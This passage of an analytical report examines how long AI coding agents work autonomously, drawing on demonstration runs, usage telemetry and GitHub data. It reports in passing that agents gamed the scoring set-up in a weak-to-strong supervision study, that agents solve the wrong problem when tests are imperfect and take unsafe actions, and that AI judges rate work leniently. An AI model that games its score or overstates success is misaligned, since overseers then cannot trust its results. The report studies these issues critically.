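Carlini's biggest intervention came when the agents reached Linux. Until then, they could easily divide the work by each taking a different failing test or small program. But Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was to compile most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in one of the files Claude's compiler had handled, and different agents could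 look for different faults. So although nobody sat with the agents while they worked, they didn't go two weeks without human input.

Carlini openly reports the compiler's defects. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because Claude's version of that code came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The compiler fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed.

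Anyone can download the code, and Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed it as an outsider. He called it "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*) and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. That is impressive for $20,000, but textbooks already explain how to build compilers. The agents had no internet access, but language models train on large amounts of public code, probably including compilers.

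Carlini also reports giving the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These earlier attempts make his report more informative than a single success would be, because the task stayed roughly the same while the models changed.

### Eight hundred fixes and a research project

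In April 2026, Claude made 800 fixes to errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that this was equivalent to four years of human work. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 8,000 hours, or about ten hours per fix. By METR's rule, this is closer to a ten-hour task done 800 times than to a four-year task, unless the fixes depended heavily on one another.

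Ten hours of skilled work is still a lot to hand over, and the thousandfold fall in errors is a better sign of usefulness than the number of lines of code. But the four-year estimate came from an engineer who had reason to be pleased with the result. Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude ran, how often the engineer stepped in or how many fixes failed. Outsiders also can't see the code.

The same month, Anthropic published a project in which agents did research instead of maintenance. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters if people are one day to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. Anthropic scored the answers by the share of a performance gap that each method recovered:

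gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. In the example, these results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

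The 800 hours are a total across agents working in parallel, so the project took much less calendar time. Two people each working a 40-hour week would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth as many. Given 800 hours, they would presumably have recovered more than 23%, though perhaps not 97%.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models of the kind Anthropic sells, possibly because the agents kept searching until they found methods that suited the particular test set-up, a common risk in any long search for a higher score. The 97% figure measures success on the rubric, and the original problem of supervising stronger models in practice remains unsolved.

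### Runs from the second half of 2026

By September, an internal Anthropic model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The run took 11 days and produced over 13.4 million lines.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with £1 million in funding over five years to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and ran an independent checking tool on it. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof checks out. He had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas Anthropic's proof is complete.

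Buzzard still has work to do, because he also promised additions to Lean's shared mathematics library, which are under way, and a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will provide such a guide. Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 exposition, and Buzzard says it adds nothing to the mathematics. The proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the entire library on a machine with 96 processor cores.

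In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it is based on. He found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones, proving only what the final theorem needs. The code is therefore usable as a proof but much less useful as a foundation for other people's work.

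OpenAI described a more commercial project in November. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang, whose team built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks with Codex agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, isolated the agents from other systems, and reviewed their pull requests in batches. Yang also warned that agents can write low-quality code and take unsafe actions, and he described engineers as managers of agents. Of the runs described here, this one probably produced the most useful software, since the result is a real product, and probably also received the most human attention.

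| Run | Length | Who set the task | What checked the work | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | close to a week | Cursor | judge agents, and automatic checks that were often failing | yes |
| C compiler | two weeks | Carlini | existing test suites, Carlini's own tests, GCC | yes |
| 800 fixes | not given | Anthropic staff | the rate of errors | no |
| Safety research | 800 agent-hours | Anthropic researchers | a scoring rubric written by people | Anthropic published the results |
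| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Anthropic | Lean | yes |
| ChatGPT advertising | six weeks | OpenAI | layered tests and human review | no |

### Why these tasks suit long runs

Nearly all of these projects had a precise description of success before the agents started. Standards bodies publish detailed specifications of how browsers should behave, and Cursor's project included copies for the agents to consult. C has long-established test suites, and Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line.

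An agent working without a person needs another way to detect its mistakes. A developer looking at the online shop's discount bug would notice if a fix gave customers the discount twice, but an unsupervised agent notices only if a test fails. Otherwise, it builds later changes on top of the mistake. Carlini says the test has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

Tests also split the work into separate jobs. When hundreds of tests are failing, each agent can work on a different one, so adding agents speeds up progress. When Carlini's agents ran out of separate jobs, 16 of them did no better than one until he found a way to create more jobs.

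Companies improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can score the attempts, so models are likely to be strongest on tasks that can be scored this way, which are also the kind that make good demonstrations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that needs judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful.

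A run can continue despite serious problems that its tests don't cover. Carlini's tests mainly checked whether programs compiled and ran correctly, and his compiler produces code that is correct but slow. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can read it. Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' software by breaking into it, is uneasy about programmers releasing code that nobody has personally verified.

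Most business software has no specification of this quality. Working out what the software should do is a large part of the job, and developers usually write the tests afterwards, if at all. A company could have agents write the specification and tests too, but then the same misunderstanding could end up in both. The demonstrations are more relevant to work such as moving code to a new framework, where the old program shows what the new one should do. Companies have a lot of this work, and it is often what developers least want to do.

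### Successes without a count of failures

A company that tries ten ambitious projects and publishes the one that worked has shown that agents can complete such a project, but not how often they do. Carlini and Lin both describe failures, though Lin doesn't report how many times Cursor tried to build a browser. Buzzard's account of the Fermat proof covers only the successful run, and he wonders whether it cost Anthropic more than his own £1 million.

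OpenAI has published success rates for its own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A 46% success rate at around three hours implies a horizon slightly below three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

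In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the science-fiction author and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates METR-style time horizons from models' benchmark scores and finds them 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

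The size of the gap depends on the extrapolation, but METR's own warnings give reason to expect its direction. METR notes that its tasks are isolated and well defined, and that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Part of the gap also arises because OpenAI and METR measure task length by different people's hours. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them three hours might take METR's newcomers much longer.

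## What usage logs show about everyday autonomy

Telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically, comes from people's ordinary work, whereas in a demonstration a company picks the project and prepares the tests. In this data, agents usually run for less than a minute before a person takes over again. A small share of turns last far longer, and much of the argument about everyday autonomy is about how to interpret these longer turns.

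### Turn lengths

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn, counting a user's interruption as the end of the turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The longest turns did get longer, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the decline came from newcomers changing the mix of turns and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Someone who gives an agent 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once a month.

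Outsiders have found a similar pattern. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams analysed Claude Code telemetry from other firms.

| Source | Data up to | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
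|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | about 45 seconds | about 42 minutes, after a peak above 45 |
| jellyfishresearch | April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The one-minute median is the lowest value that jellyfishresearch's formula can produce, so it doesn't conflict with the other two.

Long turns account for a larger share of an agent's time than of its turns. In the same data, 5% of turns lasted at least 8 minutes and 1% lasted at least 27. Out of 1,000 turns, the longest 50 would take about 11 hours or more in total, while the shortest 500 would take at most 8 hours and 20 minutes.

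But an agent isn't necessarily busy during a long turn. jellyfishresearch found one turn that ran for over three hours because the agent was waiting for automatic checks to finish, and another in which the agent just looked something up every ten minutes. The longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits as ordinary ones, which the company takes as a sign of productivity. But they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

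OpenAI has measured the size of the tasks instead. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request made by a sample of individual Codex users. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This measure depends only on each user's largest request of the month, so someone who sends 500 small requests and one huge one counts the same as someone who sends only huge ones. It also includes requests that Codex failed to complete. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. They fit Anthropic's account of mostly brief turns with a growing number of ambitious exceptions.

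### Approvals and interruptions

In the period that Anthropic's February study covers, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

Anthropic attributes the combination to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt it. Users who have switched the prompts off have to interrupt it while it works. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

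Permission prompts never provided very close supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They evidently review the approach more carefully than the individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, so approval rates from before and after that date are not comparable.

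Studies of usage logs differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In the public logs, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Part of the difference may come from what counts as asking. The public study seems to count uses of a particular question tool, which would miss questions an agent asks at the end of an ordinary message.

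More importantly, the public logs show that users corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had stopped. Including interruptions brings the total to half. These users are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Some corrections also supply information that the user forgot to give earlier. Even so, the rate is evidence against the idea that people usually delegate a task and collect the finished result.

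### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write).

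Fixing the online shop's discount bug would involve a planning decision about whether to accept lower-case codes or show customers a clearer error message, and an execution decision about where in the program to convert the letters. In a typical session the user gives about four instructions, and Claude takes around ten actions in response to each. That number rises to about 16 when Claude makes most of the planning decisions, and falls to about eight when the user keeps control of execution.

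These shares describe interactive use well and support sceptics who say that agents execute but don't direct, but they are weaker evidence about what agents can do. The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person is there to direct. It also gives every decision the same weight, whether the choice is what to build or a smaller detail of the plan. And a shop's owner would decide how discount codes should work even if an agent could decide it well. Even so, Claude already makes about 30% of the planning decisions.

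A better test is whether an agent makes good choices. In its essay on AI research, Anthropic describes 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It judged the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

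Anthropic selected those moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So agents can sometimes direct an investigation, and they are getting better at correcting one that has gone wrong, but good human decisions are still usually better than theirs.

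### Verified and judged success

The June study also reports session success rates, which range from 15% to 92% depending on the definition and the user. For the looser measure, judged success, a model reads the whole transcript and rates whether the person succeeded, partially succeeded or failed. Verified success requires a rating of full success and hard evidence in the transcript, such as a matching commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

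| User's expertise at the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate and above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The columns differ because the right-hand one includes half-finished work, such as a fix that repairs discount codes on the shop's website but not in its phone app. The left-hand one also leaves out good work if the session contains no hard evidence of it. This may well happen when the developer tries a lower-case code in the browser, sees the discount appear and commits the change later from another program.

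Sessions that produce no code, such as when someone asks how a program works, explain little of the gap between verified and partial success. Among sessions that did change code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and partial success 89% of the time, so the rate at which agents finish the job lies somewhere in that wide range. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

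The effect of expertise may also be smaller than it looks. The classifier identifies experts partly by what they ask Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to end up with passing tests in the transcript. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about managers, who did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted.

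In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A knowledgeable person's help seems to matter most when the agent gets stuck.

Anthropic's figure for its own staff is much higher. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude judge counted a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, but it didn't require hard evidence of success. The users are also some of the most practised in the world, and they choose which problems to give Claude. The rise is more informative than the level because a lenient judge would have been lenient in November too, though part of the rise may come from engineers learning which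 tasks to hand over.

AI judges can be generous. One gave 87.5% of the public sessions at least 50 points out of 100, although users pushed back on or interrupted the agent in half of their prompts. The public logs also miss some failures, because the tool doesn't publish sessions in which the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned a further 20% of sessions, and each scored zero, the average would fall from 73 points to 59.

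### Runs without a person present

Anthropic left non-interactive use out of the June study, although it says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. Agents have the most autonomy in non-interactive runs, such as when a program starts Claude Code overnight, so the 70% and 20% shares probably understate how much agents decide across all their work.

The February study does include some of this activity, through the API. In that data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a customer's staff may also review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't see.

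*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests from Copilot's async agent and found that people did not intervene in 58% of them. When they did, the typical pull request needed two rounds. The run after the first intervention was 8.4 minutes shorter than the initial one, so initial runs must often last far longer than an ordinary Claude Code turn.

If nobody intervened in a pull request, it may have needed no correction, or everyone may have ignored it. Nadi also found that merged pull requests tended to have fewer steps in the initial run than unmerged ones. The unmerged ones may have involved harder tasks, but the finding is another reason not to assume that a long run is a good one.

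Many sessions in code editors are brief as well. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 agent sessions from professional engineers using JetBrains editors. Two thirds contained fewer than three messages from the user. Some of those may be tasks the agent finished at once, and others may be quick questions.

### Testing the deployment overhang

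Anthropic concludes from its February data that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main argument is that the longest turns should have jumped with each model release if better models had caused the growth, but they grew smoothly. Anthropic infers that something else must have caused it, such as users learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs, and that existing models must have had ability to spare.

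This inference is weaker than it sounds, because improving models could also produce a fairly smooth curve. People switch to a new model on different days and discover what it can do gradually. The published curve is a seven-day average, which smooths it further, and the product itself changes daily.

jellyfishresearch did see a jump. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile had held between 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7 it shot above 150 minutes during early adoption, and the company concluded that new models extend how long agents can run. By late April, however, it had settled near 90 minutes, back inside the old range. The spike may say more about the enthusiasts who try a new model first.

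Anthropic's second argument for an overhang uses data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the same would happen if there were no overhang and people gave the agent more freedom as it improved.

Its third argument compares the 42-minute turns with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, although Anthropic warns that the horizon measures how long tasks take people. If the agent works five times as fast as a person and is busy throughout, a 42-minute turn covers three and a half hours of human work. The longest turns would then have been close to the horizon already, and agents fail half the time on tasks of that length. Under the simple curve from the previous section, with b equal to 1, someone who wanted nine out of ten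 tasks to succeed could delegate only tasks that take a person up to about half an hour, which the agent would finish in six or seven minutes.

The rival explanation is that people limit how long agents work on their own because agents need steering. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, developers working on production software usually gave agents small tasks that took up to about a minute. They allowed 20 minutes or more for prototypes, where mistakes did little harm. These developers knew how to let an agent run for longer but chose not to on production software.

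Data from Cursor show a similar pattern. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and people merged 67% of those, so about 22% of the conversations ended in a merge. Of the conversations with 12 or more turns, over four fifths led to a pull request, and people merged 59% of those, so at least 47% ended in a merge. Steering may have improved the results, but people also talk to an agent longer when the task is worth finishing.

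The best evidence that agents can do more than most people use them for comes from comparing users of the same product. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, while nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff had five or more. Johnston and colleagues argue that if a model's ability alone determined use, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. OpenAI's staff get training, unlimited use and colleagues to learn from. At Cursor, 86.6% of the most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

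Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that over 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. That is almost twice the share OpenAI's researchers found among users outside the company over a whole week. The researchers' figure is safer because they state their counting rule, which includes only turns in separate threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds. More importantly, the comparison shows that outside users could run more agents, but not that they would get more useful work from them.

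Some overhang very likely exists, since OpenAI's staff presumably find it useful to keep five agents running. Its size depends on how many mistakes a user can tolerate, which differs between a prototype and a payment system. The change to auto mode in August offers a way to measure the overhang, because it gave many users' agents more autonomy without the users asking for it. If the agents' turns grew longer and users accepted as much of the work as before, the old permission prompts were holding agents back. Anthropic says that auto mode users in its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but that compares people who chose the setting with people who didn't.

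### How much agents do outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Tool calls exaggerate this concentration, as Anthropic notes, because coding takes many small steps. If a software task needed 50 tool calls and every other task needed 10, software could make up half of the calls but only a sixth of the tasks. The figure is therefore weaker support than it seems for the sceptics' reply that software is a special case.

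Use of coding agents has since spread beyond software development. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Outside OpenAI, the number of people who use Codex mainly for something other than software development has grown more than a hundredfold since August 2025, from a small base. Within OpenAI, the average lawyer or recruiter now produces over 85% of their AI output with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average user in a legal role at other organisations.

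None of this shows that agents do the other work well. Outside software occupations, people reached verified success in 26% of their Claude Code sessions, close to the 30% for software workers. But a lawyer who has Claude write a script that finds missing clauses in contracts is using it to make software. The result suggests that people need less coding knowledge than before, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could be trusted with the contracts themselves. Anthropic attributes software's lead partly to code being easy to test, and notes that checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take considerable effort.

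## Agent-written code in public repositories

Most usage logs belong to the companies that sell coding agents, so outsiders have to trust the totals those companies publish. Public code is easier to check, because anyone can open a project on GitHub, read what an agent contributed and see whether people merged it. Researchers have searched well over 100,000 projects for signs of agents and found that agents are common and that people merge much of their work. But much of that work is in tiny personal projects, and the counts can miss work that agents didn't mark as theirs.

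### How outsiders recognise an agent's work

Agents' contributions often carry the agent's name, whereas outsiders can hardly ever identify autocompleted code, because it enters a file as if the developer had typed it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that dozens of agents leave on GitHub.

If Claude Code fixed the online shop's discount bug in a public project, its commit might end with a line naming Claude as co-author. The project might also contain a file called CLAUDE.md, which explains the code to the agent. Codex has often started its branch names with "codex/". Google's agent Jules opens pull requests from its own bot account.

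| Trace | Why it can overcount | Why it can undercount |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line in a commit | the developer may have written most of the change | users can switch the line off or make the commit themselves |
| Configuration or guidance file | the file may remain after the team stops using the agent | many developers keep such files out of the public project |
| Branch name | a person may have rewritten the agent's changes | users can change the prefix, and some agents don't create branches |
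| Bot account | developers can add their own commits to the bot's pull request | many agents work under the user's account |

The methods often give different results. In the autumn of 2025, more than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had no commits or pull requests signed by one. Their developers may have set up an agent and never used it, or used it constantly with the signature switched off. Robbes and colleagues found guidance files with instructions for the agent never to sign anything.

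About 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them private by naming them in .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of the shared code. But .gitignore itself is usually public, so a project that hides CLAUDE.md this way still reveals that someone probably uses Claude Code.

Some traces are too ambiguous to use. The agent Aider reads a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects have a file of that name for human readers, so the researchers don't count it. Even a reliable trace can't show how closely a person supervised the agent.

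### The marker that Codex lost

A change in one product can distort these counts, as happened with Codex. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found about 1.1 million pull requests from "codex/" branches between June and August 2025. Codex's pull-request marker stopped appearing in November, according to Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents*, an index of agent activity on GitHub. OpenAI presumably changed how the product labels its work.

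Amplifying now credits Codex with about 125,000 pull requests a week and Claude Code with 455,000, but warns that the Codex figure is too low. OpenAI reported that the number of Codex users tripled in early 2026, but the undercount could make it look as if developers were abandoning Codex.

Losing the marker that identifies agent pull requests also spoils comparisons between agents and people. Suppose developers open 100 pull requests a week, 60 of them with Codex. If the Codex marker disappears, the count of agent pull requests falls from 60 to zero and the count of human ones rises from 40 to 100, though nobody has changed how they work. In any study that then measures "human" code, 60% of the pull requests counted as human would be from Codex.

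Commits without agent marks probably already include agent-written code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, compared such commits in older and newer projects. The median commit added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. The researchers consider it implausible that people nearly tripled the size of their commits, and suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked ones.

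Markers can also change meaning. A file called AGENTS.md once indicated Codex, but many agents now read it, so it no longer identifies any one of them. PRArena, a website that ranks agents by how many of their pull requests people merge, had no data on Claude Code in October 2025, because the agent didn't open pull requests until late September.

### How many projects use agents

Robbes and colleagues have repeated their estimate as agents have spread. Their samples include only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which are user bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

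| Projects | Date of the data | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Established projects | mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| 128,018 established projects | 21 February 2026 | 22–29% |
| 127,670 of the established projects | early April 2026 | 26–33% |
| 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 | early April 2026 | 72–76% |

The bottom row comes from the June 2026 study of new projects. Its lower estimate is a plain count. 7,680 projects had agent files or mentioned them in .gitignore, and another 1,510 had only signed commits or pull requests, for a total of 9,190, or 72%.

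The higher estimate allows for agents that left no trace at all. Among projects with agent files, 73% also had signed work. The researchers assume the same rate elsewhere, so the 1,510 projects would be 73% of the agent users without files:

1,510 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 2,060

That adds about 550 projects and raises the share to 76%. The true share could be higher, since people who keep their agent files private may also be more likely to turn off the signature.

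A single trace of an agent is enough to count as adoption, but many of the new projects used agents much more. Among projects with traces, agents had helped with over a fifth of the commits in 41% of the new projects, compared with 21% of the older ones. There was also a small rise at the top of the range, among projects where agents had helped with more than 80% of commits.

However, new projects differ from ordinary software in that many are tools for AI agents. One developer created 110 of the projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft did. The requirement of 100 commits may also favour agent users, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. A new project has had only a few months to reach that number, and it gets there sooner if an agent is writing the commits.

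The data on project age fit that worry. Agent files appeared in 72% of the newest projects but only 44% of those about half a year old. Agents were spreading quickly over those months, which would also produce this pattern, so the size of the bias is unclear.

Using an agent at all is also far more common than using one heavily. Raida (2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars each in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*. The study appeared in July 2026, but the pull requests date from May to July 2025, when several of the agents had just launched.

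The typical project had one or two agent pull requests in those three months, but the average was nearly 11, so a small number of projects produced most of them. Projects with five or fewer contributors averaged more agent pull requests than larger ones, and a larger share of their contributors took part.

The finding about contributors is partly arithmetic. Every project in the sample had at least one agent pull request, and one person handling it makes up 20% of a five-person project but only 1% of a hundred-person one. The person who reviewed the agent's work usually also made any corrections, which is a weaker check than having a second reader.

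In a study published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (named blocks of code), including those that nobody had signed as AI-written. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by US developers, and that AI had raised the number of code contributions by 3.6%. Their data end in 2024, before the first release of Claude Code, so the result concerns chatbots and autocomplete. The 29% is a share of functions, so it can't be compared with the 22–29% in the table, which is the share of projects with any trace.

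### GitHub's commit totals

GitHub's own figures cover far more activity than any outside sample. In early April 2026, its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that "there were 1 billion commits in 2025" and that the rate had reached 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That rate would produce 14 billion commits in a year, an apparent fourteenfold rise that very likely comes from a change in what GitHub counts.

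| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 986 million | 2025 | "code pushes" or "commits" |
| close to 5 billion | 2025 | commits sent and received by public projects, leaving out some automated activity |
| 12.9 billion | October 2024 to September 2025 | commits |
| 275 million a week | early April 2026 | commits |
| 34.3 billion | October 2025 to September 2026 | commits |
| 7.4 billion a month | reported in October 2026 | commits |

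The smallest figure comes from GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, which uses "pushes" and "commits" interchangeably. A push uploads one or more commits, so ten commits uploaded together count as one push. The figure of 5 billion comes from *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, which Xu, Zamora and colleagues (2026) wrote for the World Intellectual Property Organization with GitHub's help.

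GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes. In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) reports 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, 2.7 times the 12.9 billion recorded in the same series the year before.

The earlier total averages about 248 million commits a week, close to the 275 million that Daigle described as a surge. If his figure belongs to the same series, most of the growth came after April. By October the rate was about 1.7 billion a week, based on the monthly figure in Goodtech's *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026). GitHub has suffered outages and is rebuilding its infrastructure to cope, which shows that the load is real.

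More commits don't mean proportionately more software, because an agent may commit after each small step while a developer might commit once at the end of an afternoon. Among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without, but GitHub cautions that the link may not be causal.

Pull requests are closer to complete tasks. GitHub says agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September number at 110 million, about six times the March number.

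These figures also imply that pull requests without a detected agent rose from about 90 million in March (108 million minus about 18 million from agents) to as many as 165 million in September (out of up to 275 million). People are unlikely to have opened so many more on their own within six months. Conventional bots may account for some of the increase, but undetected agents probably account for much of it, and GitHub describes its 40% as a minimum.

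### Merge rates

Merge rates are the simplest evidence of whether people accept agents' code. Popescu and colleagues compared roughly 91,000 pull requests by five agents with about 21,000 that they attributed to people, all from June to August 2025. People merged pull requests from Claude Code and Codex more often than human ones, and those from Copilot and Devin less often.

Differences in merge rates between agents partly reflect how each product works. With Codex, the developer usually reviews and corrects the code privately, and opens a pull request only when satisfied. Copilot opens a draft pull request first and makes its corrections in public. In October 2025, PRArena listed a merge rate of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Leaving out drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%, which put it ahead of Codex.

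Many of the merges also involved little public review. Half of the merged Codex pull requests took about 30 seconds or less to merge. That is too little time to read a substantial change, so either the developer had already checked it in Codex or nobody checked it.

Human pull requests were often quick too, with 43% of the merged ones taking less than ten minutes. Many developers work alone and use pull requests to organise their work, with no one else to object. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 52% of Claude Code's and 40% of human ones. A merge in such a project shows that the owner accepted the code, perhaps without reading it.

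Popular projects are a harder test because contributors have to convince strangers to accept their code. In these projects, Copilot's pull requests took about as long to merge as those written by humans, which suggests similar scrutiny, but their merge rate was about 27 percentage points lower. This is probably the fairest of these comparisons, although it covers only one agent in its first few months, and Copilot's draft pull requests lower its merge rate.

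Even in popular projects, agents and people don't get the same tasks. Sellers tell customers to give agents straightforward work, and sensible developers would do so anyway. A hypothetical project shows how much this can matter:

| Who did the work | Easy tasks merged | Hard tasks merged | All tasks merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
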